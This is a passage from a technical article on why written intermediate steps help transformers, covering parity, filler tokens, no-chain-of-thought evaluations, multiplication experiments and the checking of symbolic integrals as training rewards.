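These theorems concern whether suitable weights exist, but training may not find them. Feng and colleagues therefore trained small transformers on a million problems of each type, with or without the steps, and tested them on 100,000 others. The expressions had four, five or six operators, and the systems of equations had three, four or five variables.

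A three-layer model that wrote out its steps was nearly perfectly accurate at every level of difficulty. A solution to five equations takes about 500 tokens, so the model had to produce long sequences almost without error. Direct-answer models with three, four or five layers mostly stayed below 60% accuracy and did particularly badly on equations. Their accuracy usually improved with more layers and fell sharply as the problems grew.

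Limited depth would produce this pattern, but the pattern doesn't show that these direct models had reached the theoretical limit. An expression with six operators is very small, and nothing in the theorems prevents a five-layer network from handling it. The models also received very different amounts of guidance during training. For the same system of equations, the loss covered hundreds of tokens of worked solution for the models trained on steps, but only the values of the variables for the direct models. The direct models may have failed because suitable weights existed but training could not find them.

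The step-by-step models generalized beyond their training examples. In a separate test, a three-layer model trained on expressions with 1 to 15 operators performed well on expressions with 16 to 18 operators.

### Parity, which is easy to represent and hard to learn

Parity separates the two kinds of failure more clearly. The task is to decide whether the number of 1s in a set of bits is odd, which a shallow threshold circuit can do. For three bits, let $T_k$ be 1 if at least $k$ of them are 1, and 0 otherwise. Then $T_1-T_2+T_3$ is 1 when the count is odd and 0 when it is even. Longer inputs need more gates but no more depth, so parity is in TC⁰.

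Wies, Levine and Shashua (2022), in *Sub-Task Decomposition Enables Learning in Sequence to Sequence Tasks*, studied a version in which only half of the input bits count and the model has to learn which half. The difficulty is already visible when three bits count. Write each 0 as $+1$ and each 1 as $-1$, so that the correct answer is the product $y=x_1x_2x_3$. Take a simple model that adds up its inputs with adjustable weights,

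$$f=w_1x_1+w_2x_2+\dots+w_dx_d ,$$

and train it to reduce the average of $\frac12(f-y)^2$. Training changes each weight according to the slope of this loss. If $E$ stands for the average over all possible inputs, the slope for $w_1$ is

$$E[(f-y)x_1]=w_1-E[x_2x_3]=w_1 .$$

The last step holds because $x_2x_3$ is $+1$ for half of the inputs and $-1$ for the other half. The slope has the same form for a bit that doesn't affect the answer, so it can't be used to tell that $x_1$ matters, and training moves every weight towards zero.

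Suppose the model also has a weight $w_{12}$ for the product $x_1x_2$. The slope of the loss with respect to this weight is $w_{12}-E[x_3]$, which again equals $w_{12}$. A model that uses only two of the three relevant bits still does no better than guessing, so training can't build on partial success. Only a weight for the full product $x_1x_2x_3$ gets a useful signal.

A similar limit applies to a real network. Let $g$ be the rate at which the network's output changes with one of its weights. The hidden set of bits affects the slope for that weight only through the term $E[yg]$. Since the parities of different sets are uncorrelated, the squares of this term add up to at most $E[g^2]$ over all hidden sets. If there are $N$ such sets, the average square is at most $E[g^2]/N$. With 8 bits of which 4 count, $N$ is 70. With 32 bits of which 16 count, $N$ is about 601 million, which leaves almost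 no signal.

If the training example also states the intermediate answer $x_1x_2$, the slope for $w_{12}$ on that part of the task becomes $w_{12}-1$, so training moves the weight directly towards its correct value of 1. There are only 496 possible pairs among 32 bits. Once the model has written the parity of a pair, it can treat the result as a new bit and combine it with another.

Wies and colleagues arranged the intermediate answers as a tree. With 16 relevant bits, the model learns the parities of eight pairs, then of four groups of four, two groups of eight and finally the whole set. They proved that a simple recurrent network can learn the task this way in a polynomial number of training updates. The error rate of the final answer is at most the sum of the error rates of the individual steps. Without the intermediate answers, getting the error rate clearly below 50% takes an exponential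 number of updates.

The experiments used a transformer the size of BERT-base, a widely used language model of the time. When trained on the 32-bit task with only final answers, it had learned nothing after more than two million updates, but it learned the task easily with the intermediate answers.

The proof of exponential difficulty covers only training in which every update uses the average over all the data. Other researchers have shown that training on small random samples can learn parities efficiently from specially designed starting weights. A different theorem by Wies and colleagues has no such exception, though it rests on standard assumptions from cryptography or complexity theory. It shows that no efficient method can learn some problems from final answers alone, yet a network can learn them from suitable intermediate answers. Intermediate answers can make any problem with an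 efficient algorithm learnable if they include the result of every gate in a circuit that solves it. Such answers provide a lot of help. For parity, they effectively reveal which bits belong together, and someone has to know the method in advance to write them.

Modular arithmetic has some of the same difficulty. A model that ignores one random number in a sum modulo 11 can do no better than guess, because all eleven answers remain equally likely. In ordinary arithmetic, a model that ignores a small term often still gets the first digits right and can improve from there. Feng and colleagues chose modular arithmetic to simplify their theory, but it may therefore have made the task unusually hard to learn from answers alone. The results on polynomial products in *CALT* are consistent with this, since direct answers were far more accurate with ordinary whole numbers than modulo 7.

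### Corrupted steps and filler tokens

If written steps help because of their content, removing or corrupting that content should affect performance. Feng and colleagues tested this on expressions with ten operators. They omitted a fraction of the steps from the training data and changed one random token in the same fraction of the remaining steps.

| Share omitted, and share of the rest corrupted | Accuracy |
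|---|---|
| 0% | 100.0% |
| 10% | 98.5% |
| 20% | 97.6% |
| 30% | 95.8% |

In the last row, only about half of the original steps survived intact, but the model can still learn the correct result of $5\times10$. Random errors vary, so the correct result remains by far the most common one in the data. The row therefore doesn't show that the content of the steps matters little.

Filler tokens are a better test because they have no useful content. The commercial models of 2023 gained nothing from them, and Pfau and colleagues left open whether this was a basic limit of transformers or might change with scale. In *Recent LLMs can use filler tokens or problem repeats*, Greenblatt (2025) found that many newer models do benefit. The earliest model with a measurable gain was Anthropic's Claude 3 Opus.

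His arithmetic test consists of computer-generated expressions with five to seven operations on integers from −99 to 99. One of them is

$$(77-(-56))-\bigl(-65-\bigl(\lfloor(-35\cdot23)/30\rfloor\cdot(-68)\bigr)\bigr),$$

where the half-brackets mean rounding down. The answer is 2,034, and getting there takes a chain of five operations that each need the previous result. The models saw ten solved examples and then had to give a number immediately. In some trials, the prompt also contained the numbers from 1 to 100 as filler, or ten copies of the problem.

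| Model | No additions | Counting to 100 | Ten copies of the problem |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 10.5% | 10.3% | 10.8% |
| DeepSeek V3 | 16.7% | 18.0% | 17.2% |
| GPT-5.2 | 25.0% | 26.2% | 33.3% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 43.2% | 56.8% | 60.3% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 46.8% | 58.7% | 59.8% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 53.2% | 31.8% | 68.3% |

Repeating the problem was more reliable than adding filler, probably because a model reads from left to right. It can draw on the whole problem at every position in the second copy, but not at the start of the first. Filler made Gemini 3 Pro much worse, and the reason isn't clear from the results.

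Extra text could also help by changing how a model interprets the prompt, without any additional computation. *Reading Between the Dots* provides evidence against this for two open models, DeepSeek V3 and Kimi K2. The paper took the internal values a model had stored at the filler positions for one problem and inserted them while the model was working on another. The answers changed accordingly, so the model must have been using those positions to compute. But filler barely helped DeepSeek V3 on Greenblatt's expressions, which suggests that a model can use filler for some calculations and not others.

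Filler helps, but much less than written reasoning does. Greenblatt also collected 907 fairly easy competition problems. Claude Opus 4.5 solved 45.2% of them when it answered immediately and 51.0% after filler that counted to 300. Counting to 3,000 did not help further. When the model could write up to 12,000 tokens of reasoning, it solved 90.6%, so filler closed only about an eighth of the gap. Most of the benefit of written reasoning must come from something filler can't provide, and the obvious candidate is that each written result is available to the next step.

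### What current models can answer at once

Older tests are a poor measure of how well models do without written reasoning. On past problems from well-known American competitions and on the MATH dataset, Claude Opus 4.5 gave the right answer immediately 80 to 90% of the time, but its success was unrelated to the problems' difficulty. Greenblatt took this as a sign that the model had memorised answers, so he chose more obscure problems for his own collection.

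On those problems, accuracy fell as difficulty rose, as usual. The model solved about half of the problems that it estimated would take a strong high-school student three to four minutes. For example, it correctly counted the ways to handcuff an octopus's eight tentacles in pairs (105), but not the three-digit palindromes that are multiples of 11 (eight).

Newer models do considerably better. *Estimating GPT-6 Astra's no-CoT Time Horizon* (2026) reports tests from September 2026 in which OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra had to give its final answer as the first token and used no hidden reasoning tokens.

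| Test | GPT-5.5 | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic | 100% | 100% |
| School word problems (GSM1k) | 84% | 97% |
| Competition mathematics | 39% | 77% |
| Following a chain of lookups | 63% | 100% |

The competition problems are apparently nearly the same set that Greenblatt used. Filler that counted to 500 raised Astra's score on them by another 12.4 points. The lookup test is the most relevant to the argument about depth, because each lookup depends on the one before it. Astra made no mistakes even with ten lookups in a row.

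The same tests also give a time horizon, the length of task that a model completes half of the time, measured by how long people need for it. Without written reasoning, GPT-5.5 had a horizon of about three minutes. Astra's is probably between 15 and 40 minutes, but this is a rough estimate. Astra scored almost perfectly on so many tests that the data no longer showed where it begins to fail, so the calculation adds ten imaginary tests with long tasks and assumes it would score zero on them. Without those, the estimate is 2.5 hours. Leaving out the tests that Astra had nearly mastered gives 9.2 minutes.

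These results show that a large network can work out much more before its first token than experiments with small direct-answer models suggested, but not that question-answer pairs are enough to teach it to do so. Models like Astra learn from enormous amounts of text, including worked solutions, and nobody has trained a comparable model on final answers alone. Their ability to answer without writing out steps may depend heavily on steps they saw in training.

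Even the assumption of a fixed number of layers may not hold for the newest models. According to a report in The Information, relayed by Trade The News, Astra can pass its internal state through the same block of layers several times before producing the next word, and OpenAI has limited this so that the model's written reasoning stays readable. The machine-learning writer Raschka treats such accounts as rumours. If every problem gets the same maximum number of repetitions, the depth is larger but still fixed, and the theorems of Feng and colleagues still apply. If the number can grow with the problem, the model can carry out longer chains of dependent operations without writing them down.

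## Multiplying four-digit numbers

The theorems about a fixed number of layers don't rule out multiplication. *Lower Bounds for Chain-of-Thought Reasoning in Hard-Attention Transformers* (2025) notes that multiplying numbers of any length is in TC⁰, so a transformer can in principle write a product without intermediate steps. Small networks trained on question-answer pairs still often fail at it, as Agarwal and colleagues' did on four-digit numbers. Multiplication is one of the few tasks for which researchers have trained the same network on the same problems with and without steps, then examined its internals to see what the steps changed.

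### How one digit depends on the others

Number the digits from the right, starting at 0. Then 12 has the digits $a_0=2$ and $a_1=1$, and 34 has $b_0=4$ and $b_1=3$. In long multiplication, the product $a_ib_j$ belongs in column $i+j$, so column $k$ adds up to

$$s_k=\sum_{i+j=k}a_ib_j .$$

Adding the carry from the column to the right gives a number that Bai, Pres and colleagues (2025), in *Why Can't Transformers Learn Multiplication?*, call the running sum. It determines both the digit $c_k$ of the answer and the next carry $r_k$:

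$$\hat c_k=s_k+r_{k-1},\qquad c_k=\hat c_k \bmod 10,\qquad r_k=\lfloor \hat c_k/10\rfloor ,$$

with $r_{-1}=0$. For $12\times34$, column 0 contains $2\cdot4=8$, so the last digit is 8 and nothing carries over. Column 1 contains $2\cdot3+1\cdot4=10$, which gives the digit 0 and a carry of 1. Column 2 contains $1\cdot3=3$, and the carry makes it 4. The answer is 408.

Two four-digit numbers have sixteen digit products in seven columns. One of the training problems of Bai and colleagues was $8331\times5015$:

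| Column | Digit products | Column sum | Carry in | Running sum | Digit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1·5 | 5 | 0 | 5 | 5 |
| 1 | 1·1 + 3·5 | 16 | 0 | 16 | 6 |
| 2 | 1·0 + 3·1 + 3·5 | 18 | 1 | 19 | 9 |
| 3 | 1·5 + 3·0 + 3·1 + 8·5 | 48 | 1 | 49 | 9 |
| 4 | 3·5 + 3·0 + 8·1 | 23 | 4 | 27 | 7 |
| 5 | 3·5 + 8·0 | 15 | 2 | 17 | 7 |
| 6 | 8·5 | 40 | 1 | 41 | 1 |
| 7 | none | 0 | 4 | 4 | 4 |

The digits, read from bottom to top, form 41,779,965. The digit in column 3 depends on four products, which together use all eight digits of the problem, and on six more products through the carry. This is a long-range dependency because the model must combine information from across the input to write one digit.

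A model that uses only some of the products gains little accuracy. If the digits are random and the model has everything it needs for column 3 except $a_1b_2$, its best guess is right 27% of the time. If $a_2b_1$ is missing too, that falls to about 15%, compared with 10% for a blind guess. Training therefore provides only a weak signal until the model combines nearly all the products, much as with parity.

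### Removing the steps a few at a time

Deng and colleagues developed their method of internalising steps mainly on this task. They write every number backwards, so that the model starts with the last digit, as people do on paper. For $12\times34$, the steps are $12\cdot4=48$ and $12\cdot30=360$, and the training line gets shorter at each stage:

| Stage | Problem | Steps | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|
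| 0 | 2 1 × 4 3 | 8 4 + 0 6 3 | 8 0 4 |
| 1 | 2 1 × 4 3 | 4 + 0 6 3 | 8 0 4 |
| 2 | 2 1 × 4 3 | + 0 6 3 | 8 0 4 |
| 3 | 2 1 × 4 3 | 0 6 3 | 8 0 4 |
| 4 | 2 1 × 4 3 | 6 3 | 8 0 4 |
| 5 | 2 1 × 4 3 | 3 | 8 0 4 |
| 6 | 2 1 × 4 3 | | 8 0 4 |

With longer numbers, they removed eight tokens after each pass through the training data. On seven-digit numbers, training failed when they removed 16 tokens at a time, and went much worse when they removed the steps from the end instead of the beginning. After each cut, they also had to reset the optimizer, the procedure that adjusts the weights, because it keeps statistics from earlier updates that no longer apply. On nine-digit numbers, they show two runs that differed only in their random starting point, one of which never recovered after the last steps were removed. These failures may explain why Nye and colleagues found no lasting benefit from a scratchpad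 removed all at once.

All the models in this table started from GPT-2 Small, which has 12 layers and 117 million parameters, and were trained on 808,000 problems of each size.

| Training | 4 × 4 digits | 5 × 5 | 7 × 7 | 9 × 9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Question-answer pairs | 29% | 1% | 0% | 0% |
| Internalised steps | 100% | 95% | 95% | 99% |
| Written steps | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |

On nine-digit numbers, the model with internalised steps answered about 11 times as fast as the one that wrote them out. With eleven-digit numbers, the model could not internalise all the steps, but by writing out some of them it still solved over 70% of the problems, four times as fast as the model that wrote out every step. Internalising kept only part of the benefit of written steps on the GSM8K word problems, where GPT-2 Small scored 13% with direct-answer training, 30% with internalised steps and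 41% with written ones.

### The same small network with and without steps

Bai and colleagues looked for the smallest transformer that could learn four-digit multiplication this way. It had two layers with four attention heads each, and they trained it from random weights on 80,800 problems. For $8331\times5015$, the steps list the product of 8331 and each digit of 5015, shifted into place, and the running subtotals. They trained a second copy of the network on the same problems with only the answers.

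The network with internalised steps got every test problem right. The direct-answer network got about 81% of the digits right but only about 1% of the products, since one wrong digit makes the whole product wrong. Training it for 60 passes through the data instead of 13 made no difference. A network with 12 layers and eight heads did no better, getting 1% of products and 80% of digits right.

The direct-answer network also solved only about 1% of its own training problems, so it did not show the usual sign of too little data, which is memorising the examples and failing on new ones. Feng and colleagues' experiments did not establish whether their direct-answer models lacked the depth for the task or failed to learn it. Here the network was deep enough, because the network with internalised steps has the same design and receives the same input, but training did not find weights that solved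 the problems.

The loss for each digit shows that the network quickly learned $c_0$, $c_1$ and $c_7$, at the two ends of the product, and later $c_2$, but never learned $c_3$ to $c_6$. Once the other digits were learned, only these middle digits still produced a training signal, but their loss stayed flat. The same happened with 12 layers. *Language Models are Symbolic Learners in Arithmetic* (2024) reports a similar pattern in two much larger language models, Gemma-2-2B and Llama-3.1-8B. Their accuracy was high at both ends of a product and low in the middle, regardless of the size of the training set.

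Bai and colleagues used three methods to find out what the successful network did differently. They first changed one digit of a problem at random and measured how much each network's scores for each answer digit shifted. In the network with internalised steps, changing an input digit shifted the scores for every answer digit that depends on it. In the direct-answer network, changing some input digits hardly shifted the scores for the middle answer digits that depend on them.

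They then trained probes, which are simple linear formulas that estimate a quantity from a network's internal vectors. A probe recovered the running sum $\hat c_k$ much more accurately from the network with internalised steps than from the other network. A successful probe shows that the information is present, but the network may not be using it.

The attention patterns show how two layers can be enough. To write $c_2$, the network needs $a_2b_0$, $a_1b_1$ and $a_0b_2$, plus the carry from the columns to the right. It reads the first number before the second, so when it reaches $b_0$ it can already combine that digit with $a_2$. The first layer stores information about this pair at the position of $b_0$, and about the pairs $a_1b_1$ and $a_0b_2$ at the position of $b_2$. Attention heads in the second layer retrieve this information when the network is about to write $c_2$. The network therefore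 does much of the computation for each digit in parallel, at different positions, before writing it.

The two networks also represent digits differently. In the final layer of the successful network, the ten digits form the corners of a pentagonal prism, with even digits on one pentagon and odd digits on the other. This circular arrangement suits arithmetic in which 0 follows 9. Bai and colleagues found no clear pattern in the direct-answer network.

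### Putting the running sum into the loss

If the direct-answer network fails because it never learns to compute the running sum, then training it to do so should help. Bai and colleagues tested this by adding a second term to the loss. At each position of the answer, a linear formula reads the output of an attention head in the second layer and predicts the running sum. Writing $z_i^h$ for the prediction from head $h$ at position $i$, the full loss is

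$$L=L_{\text{answer}}+\lambda\cdot\frac12\sum_{h=1}^{2}\frac18\sum_{i=0}^{7}\bigl(z_i^h-\hat c_i\bigr)^2 ,$$

where $\lambda$ sets the weight of the new term. For $8331\times5015$, the targets are the eight running sums in the table above: 5, 16, 19, 49, 27, 17, 41 and 4.

With this change, the two-layer network reached 99% accuracy, although its training data and output contained no steps written as text. It learned the middle digits last, finishing with $c_5$. Its attention also stored and retrieved pairs of digits, and one head attended simultaneously to all the digits needed for an answer digit.

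Bai and colleagues describe this as learning without supervision from a chain of thought. The training text contains no chain of thought, but the eight running sums are intermediate results, and someone who knows the method has to write a program to compute them for every training problem. The finished network does not need to write out steps, but in this experiment it learned the task only when training included information about intermediate results.

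The intermediate steps also have to cover the hard part of the calculation. *Algorithmic Scratchpads and Curriculum Staging for Arithmetic Reasoning in Tiny Transformers* (2026) describes a small model that learned to write out partial products but still scored 0% on multi-digit multiplication. For $983\times43$, it correctly wrote 36,000, 2,700, 3,200, 240, 120 and 9, but gave their sum as 43,992 instead of 42,269. Its format required it to sum as many as nine numbers without writing any subtotals.

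### Success with answers alone

Other researchers have trained transformers to multiply without showing them intermediate steps. Bai and colleagues mention the example of MathGLM, from *GPT Can Solve Mathematical Problems Without a Calculator*. Yang, Ding and colleagues (2023) trained MathGLM models of several sizes from scratch on up to 50 million arithmetic problems, beginning with numbers of up to five digits and adding longer ones later. The training data break long expressions into steps, but for a single multiplication, such as $1234\times7809=9636306$, the answer directly follows the problem.

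According to figures that Deng and colleagues collected, the largest MathGLM model, with 2 billion parameters, got 95% of four-digit products and 90% of five-digit products right. A version with 100 million parameters got 80% and 56%. A model that gets 19 out of 20 products right has clearly learned the middle digits, though Bai and colleagues cite the 95% as evidence that larger models still fall short. Their own test with 12 layers shows that extra depth wasn't enough on their data, but MathGLM had far more data as well as more parameters.

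A small model can do even better. In *Positional Description Matters for Transformers Arithmetic*, Shen, Bubeck and colleagues (2023) trained a network the size of GPT-2 Small from random weights on 300,000 question-answer pairs. The numbers had one to five digits, with each length equally common. The researchers varied only how they wrote the problems. In some versions they added zeros so that all numbers had the same length, in some they reversed the digits of the product, and in one they did both.

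| Format | 4 × 4 digits | 5 × 5 digits |
|---|---|---|
| Plain | 8% | 1% |
| Product reversed | 28% | 2% |
| Zeros added | 73% | 59% |
| Zeros added and product reversed | 100% | 100% |

The training set covered less than 0.0002% of the possible pairs of five-digit numbers, so memorisation can't explain the last row. When Shen and colleagues trained on numbers of up to 15 digits, the same format gave nearly perfect results up to 12 digits and 84% for two 15-digit numbers. With a maximum of 20 digits, results on the larger numbers were poor.

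This is strong evidence that a transformer can learn multiplication without intermediate steps in its training. Bai and colleagues also reversed the digits but trained only on four-digit numbers, so the mixture of lengths may have mattered a great deal. Another project tested something similar.

### What easy problems teach

Qiu, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Dissecting Multiplication in Transformers*, worked with five-digit numbers and no written steps. They began with a one-layer network and varied how many digits of the second number could differ from zero. These are the results with the product reversed, where d stands for a random digit:

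| Second number | Correct products |
|---|---|
| 0000d | 99.3% |
| d000d | 22.0% |
| 000dd | 8.1% |
| 00ddd | 0.4% |
| ddddd | 0% |

The second and third rows both have two random digits. When those digits are far apart, their partial products overlap in only two columns, and nearly all the errors fall in those columns. When the digits are adjacent, the partial products overlap in more columns and accuracy is lower. So the difficulty comes from adding several products in one column, as the formula for $s_k$ suggests.

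Qiu and colleagues then tried three changes to the training on full five-digit numbers. They reversed the product, used more layers, and increased the share of easy problems.

| Changes | Correct products |
|---|---|
| None | 0% |
| Reversed product | 0% |
| Easy problems | 0% |
| More layers | 1.6% |
| More layers, reversed product | 8.7% |
| More layers, easy problems | 64.9% |
| All three | 99.9% |

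The easy problems made by far the largest difference once the network was deep enough. In each, only one digit of the second number can vary, and the rest are zero. For example, $57257\times00002=114514$ is both an ordinary question-answer pair and the first line of working for $57257\times51422$. A training set with many such problems therefore contains the steps of harder ones, as separate problems with their own answers. Shen and colleagues' mixture of lengths has the same effect, because the added zeros give short and long numbers the same format.

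This partly reconciles the results. Each example needs only a problem and its answer, not a worked solution, but someone who understands the task still has to choose the examples well. Too many easy problems also lowered accuracy, because the network then trained on too few hard ones.

In a follow-up paper, *Explaining and Tuning Transformer-based LLMs in Arithmetic Tasks with Human Strategies*, Qiu, Li and colleagues (2026) added written steps to the comparison. Each step is the product of the first number and one digit of the second.

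| Reversed product | One layer, no steps | More layers, no steps | One layer, written steps | More layers, written steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No | 0% | 79.1% | 80.2% | 99.3% |
| Yes | 0% | 99.9% | 99.6% | 100% |

In this table, written steps and extra layers substitute for each other almost equally well. Both let the network do more computations in sequence. However, the 79.1% for extra layers alone is hard to reconcile with the 1.6% in the earlier paper. The later paper doesn't mention easy problems, but its 79.1% and 99.9% are identical to the earlier results for 12-layer networks, whose training apparently included easy problems. These probably helped here too, so the table shouldn't count as evidence that depth alone is enough.

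### A space between the digits

The most recent result needed an even smaller change, a space token between every two digits. Satariyan, Cousin and Biau (2026), in *Separators Make Carry Propagation Learnable*, trained a six-layer network with 4.8 million parameters on a million problems with numbers up to 9,999. They padded shorter numbers with zeros, left the product in its normal order, and balanced the data so that problems with few carries and problems with many were both common. The network got 1% of the products right without the spaces, and 89%, 80% and 78% in three runs with them.

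The outer digits converged first and the middle ones last, and in the version without spaces the middle digits never converged. Satariyan and colleagues suggest that a space gives the network a position used only to prepare the next digit. Without it, the same internal vector has to represent one digit and predict another. But the spaces also give the network more positions for computation, as filler tokens do, and they may make it easier to line up the columns. The experiments don't separate these explanations, and the comparison includes only one run without spaces.

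This network learned from answers alone, so it is useful for testing whether a model can learn the intermediate results that Bai and colleagues had to supply. At the space before each digit, the internal vectors form a ring, and in the middle layers the position on the ring corresponds to the carry. To test whether the network uses this, the researchers inserted the vector from one problem into another with a different carry but, in nearly all cases, the same column sum. For column 3, the answer changed to the digit implied by the inserted carry in up to 84% of cases. Because the column sums matched, the vector might represent the running sum instead of the carry, but either way the network had learned an intermediate result without being shown it. Most of the remaining errors were off by one, as expected if the network's estimate of the carry was slightly off.

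Written steps still had a clear advantage. The same network reached 100% after 13,000 updates with them, but 89% at best in 100,000 updates without them. The multiplication experiments therefore suggest that steps make the task much easier to learn. They are not necessary, because more data, easier problems or a better format can partly or wholly replace them.

### Numbers on a grid

Wei (2026), in *On the Mirage of Long-Range Dependency, with an Application to Integer Multiplication*, rejects the diagnosis. On paper, each step of long multiplication involves only a few neighbouring digits. Wei argues that the model has to combine distant digits only because researchers write both numbers in a single line and ask for the answer in a fixed number of layers. Long-range dependency would then be a "mirage", a property of the format and the network together rather than of multiplication.

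To demonstrate this, Wei puts binary numbers on a grid. The cell in row $i$ and column $j$ starts with the product $a_ib_j$, which is 1 if both bits are 1 and 0 otherwise. Then every cell follows the same rule at every step. Values move diagonally towards column 0, one cell at a time, so products with the same $i+j$ end up in the same row. In column 0, each cell keeps the remainder after division by 2 and passes the carry to the next row. For $5\times7$, or 101 × 111 in binary, the five diagonals add up to 1, 1, 2, 1 and 1, starting with the last bit. Carrying turns these into 100011, which is 35.

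A network with 321 parameters learns the rule. Its input is only a cell and its eight neighbours, and a program rounds its output to whole numbers after each step, which prevents small errors from building up. Wei trained it for 15 seconds on numbers of two to six bits. It then correctly multiplied every pair tested, with numbers of up to 4,096 bits, or more than 1,200 decimal digits. No other model in this section generalises nearly as far beyond its training data.

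The result supports part of Wei's argument. The arrangement of the numbers strongly affects how hard multiplication is to learn, as the experiments with zeros, reversed products and spaces also show. But the result doesn't contradict Bai and colleagues, whose explanation concerns transformers that read a line of digits and answer immediately.

Wei's network also has a much easier task. The grid already contains every digit product and shows where each belongs, so the network only has to move values, add them and carry. Wei did not test decimal arithmetic, where the products would be larger and the carrying rule more complicated.

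Most importantly, the network learned from individual steps instead of final answers. Each training example showed an intermediate state of the grid and the correct next state, so training covered every kind of step in isolation. This guidance was more detailed than what Deng and colleagues or Bai and colleagues gave their models. The grid alone was not enough. Wei gave five other networks, including three small transformers, the same training, and all of them learned to predict single steps perfectly. When they had to apply the rule repeatedly to numbers longer than those in training, their accuracy fell to zero. The successful network applies the rule 4,106 times to multiply two 4,096-bit numbers, so it works much more like a program carrying out written steps than like a model that answers in one pass.

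## Integrals and conserved quantities checked by a program

Training Wei's grid network required the correct result of every step. For integration, a program can check a finished answer without the steps. Researchers can therefore train a model on integrals whose answers they don't know, and a user can have a model try again when its answer fails the check. Both uses depend on the check, which is less reliable than it appears.

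### Deciding whether a formula equals zero

To check a proposed antiderivative $F$ of a function $f$, a program differentiates $F$ and tests whether $F'-f$ equals zero for every $x$. The differentiation is routine, but Daniel Richardson proved in 1968 that no program can carry out the test for zero for every formula that combines $x$, rational numbers, π, log 2, exponentials, sines and absolute values. His proof uses the fact that $\sin(\pi n)$ equals zero exactly when $n$ is a whole number. Formulas with sines can therefore encode whether an equation has a solution in whole numbers, which no program can determine for every equation.

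Real checkers rely on two partial tests, one of which simplifies the difference between two expressions. If SymPy reduces it to 0, the answer is correct, but if SymPy cannot finish simplifying it, the answer may still be correct. *ASyMOB* (Shalyt, Elimelech and Kaminer, 2025), a collection of symbolic problems for testing language models, gives the example of $\frac12\sqrt{x}$, which Mathematica writes as $e^{\frac12(\log x-2\log 2)}$. SymPy also failed to recognise two of the paper's five complicated ways of writing the number 1.

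The other test evaluates $F'-f$ at specific numbers. If it equals 3 at $x=1.7$, the answer is wrong. If it is close to zero at several random points, the answer is probably right, but this doesn't prove that it is zero everywhere, and because of rounding errors someone has to choose a tolerance. Shalyt and colleagues compare an answer with the known solution at five random points and allow a difference of 0.002%. Two antiderivatives of the same function can differ by a constant, so for antiderivatives they only require the difference to be the same at all five points.

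Both tests can also run out of time. For short formulas, though, differentiation takes so little computation that it can replace integration. *Exhaustive Symbolic Integration* (2026) lists every function up to a given complexity and determines which ones have an antiderivative in the same class. The method found integrable functions that conventional computer algebra systems have trouble integrating.

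### An antiderivative that jumps

An answer can have the right derivative and still give the wrong area. Take the function $1/(2+\cos x)$. The standard method substitutes $t=\tan(x/2)$, which turns the integral into $\int 2/(3+t^2)\,dt$ and leads to

$$F(x)=\frac{2}{\sqrt3}\arctan\!\left(\frac{\tan(x/2)}{\sqrt3}\right).$$

Its derivative simplifies to $1/(2+\cos x)$, so $F$ passes the check. The area under the curve over a full period would normally be $F(2\pi)-F(0)$, which is 0 because both terms are 0. But the integrand never falls below $\frac13$, so the area must be at least $2\pi/3$. The correct value is $2\pi/\sqrt3$, or about 3.63.

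The error comes from the point $x=\pi$, where $\tan(x/2)$ goes from plus infinity to minus infinity. There $F$ drops from $\pi/\sqrt3$ to $-\pi/\sqrt3$, and the size of the drop is exactly the missing area. On both sides of the jump the derivative is correct, so differentiation doesn't reveal the problem. A different antiderivative avoids it:

$$G(x)=\frac{x}{\sqrt3}-\frac{2}{\sqrt3}\arctan\!\left(\frac{\sin x}{2+\sqrt3+\cos x}\right).$$

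$G$ has no jumps and gives $2\pi/\sqrt3$ over a full period. The two formulas agree between $-\pi$ and $\pi$ but differ by $2\pi/\sqrt3$ between $\pi$ and $3\pi$.

STACK, a program that marks students' mathematics answers, shows a special message when an answer has the right derivative but differs from the teacher's by more than a constant, telling the student to ask the teacher. For an area, a safer check is to calculate the integral numerically and compare the result with the answer.

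### Close answers and exact ones

A numerical check can accept wrong answers. *Func-JEPA* (Moreno Arcas, 2026) reports results for the same system under a loose criterion and an exact one. The system turns a formula into a vector, predicts the vector of its antiderivative and translates that back into candidate formulas. Another program then adjusts the constants. The exact criterion requires SymPy to confirm that the derivative of the answer equals the original function, while the loose one requires only that the answer give the area between $-\pi$ and $\pi$ to within 1%.

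| Version of the system | 300 test integrals, within 1% | Verified exactly | 30 hard integrals, within 1% | Verified exactly |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simplest | 95.7% | 77.3% | 90.0% | 16.7% |
| Full | 99.3% | 91.7% | 100% | 66.7% |

With the loose criterion, the simplest version seems to solve 27 of the 30 hard integrals, but SymPy could verify only five. Some of the others might be correct formulas that SymPy failed to recognise, although Moreno Arcas describes them as close approximations. The gap is also large on standard collections of integrals from other sources. Depending on the collection, 36.5 to 76.0% of the answers had a derivative within 1% of the original function, but SymPy verified only 16.5 to 35.9%.

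An approximate formula is good enough for someone who only needs the area under a curve. A loose check is more of a problem in training, because it rewards a model for answers that are close but not exact.

### Learning from checked answers

When a program supplies the reward by checking the model's answers, reinforcement learning needs only problems, not reference answers or worked solutions. It reinforces whatever led to a correct answer, including any intermediate steps the model wrote.

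A common method is group relative policy optimization, or GRPO, which compares several attempts at the same problem. If attempt $i$ receives the reward $r_i$, its advantage is

$$A_i=\frac{r_i-\text{mean}(r_1,\dots,r_G)}{\text{std}(r_1,\dots,r_G)} ,$$

where $G$ is the number of attempts and std is the standard deviation. Training makes attempts with a positive advantage more likely and those with a negative one less likely. Suppose that two of eight attempts are correct and earn a reward of 1, while the others earn 0. The correct ones then have an advantage of about 1.73 and the wrong ones about −0.58. If all eight fail, they all have the same reward, and the model learns nothing from the problem.

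This is a serious difficulty when a model can't yet solve the problems it is supposed to learn. *LADDER* (Simonds and Yoshiyama, 2025) got around it by having the model generate easier problems. The researchers collected 110 integrals that GPT-4o could solve but the 3-billion-parameter Llama 3.2 could not, and kept 100 of them for testing. They generated about 5,000 variants from the other ten by prompting a model with suggestions such as reducing an exponent or simplifying a denominator. They then asked for easier variants of the variants, up to three levels deep.

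The model wasn't always a good judge of what was easier. One example in the paper starts from the function

$$\frac{x^2+1}{x^4+2x^2+1}$$

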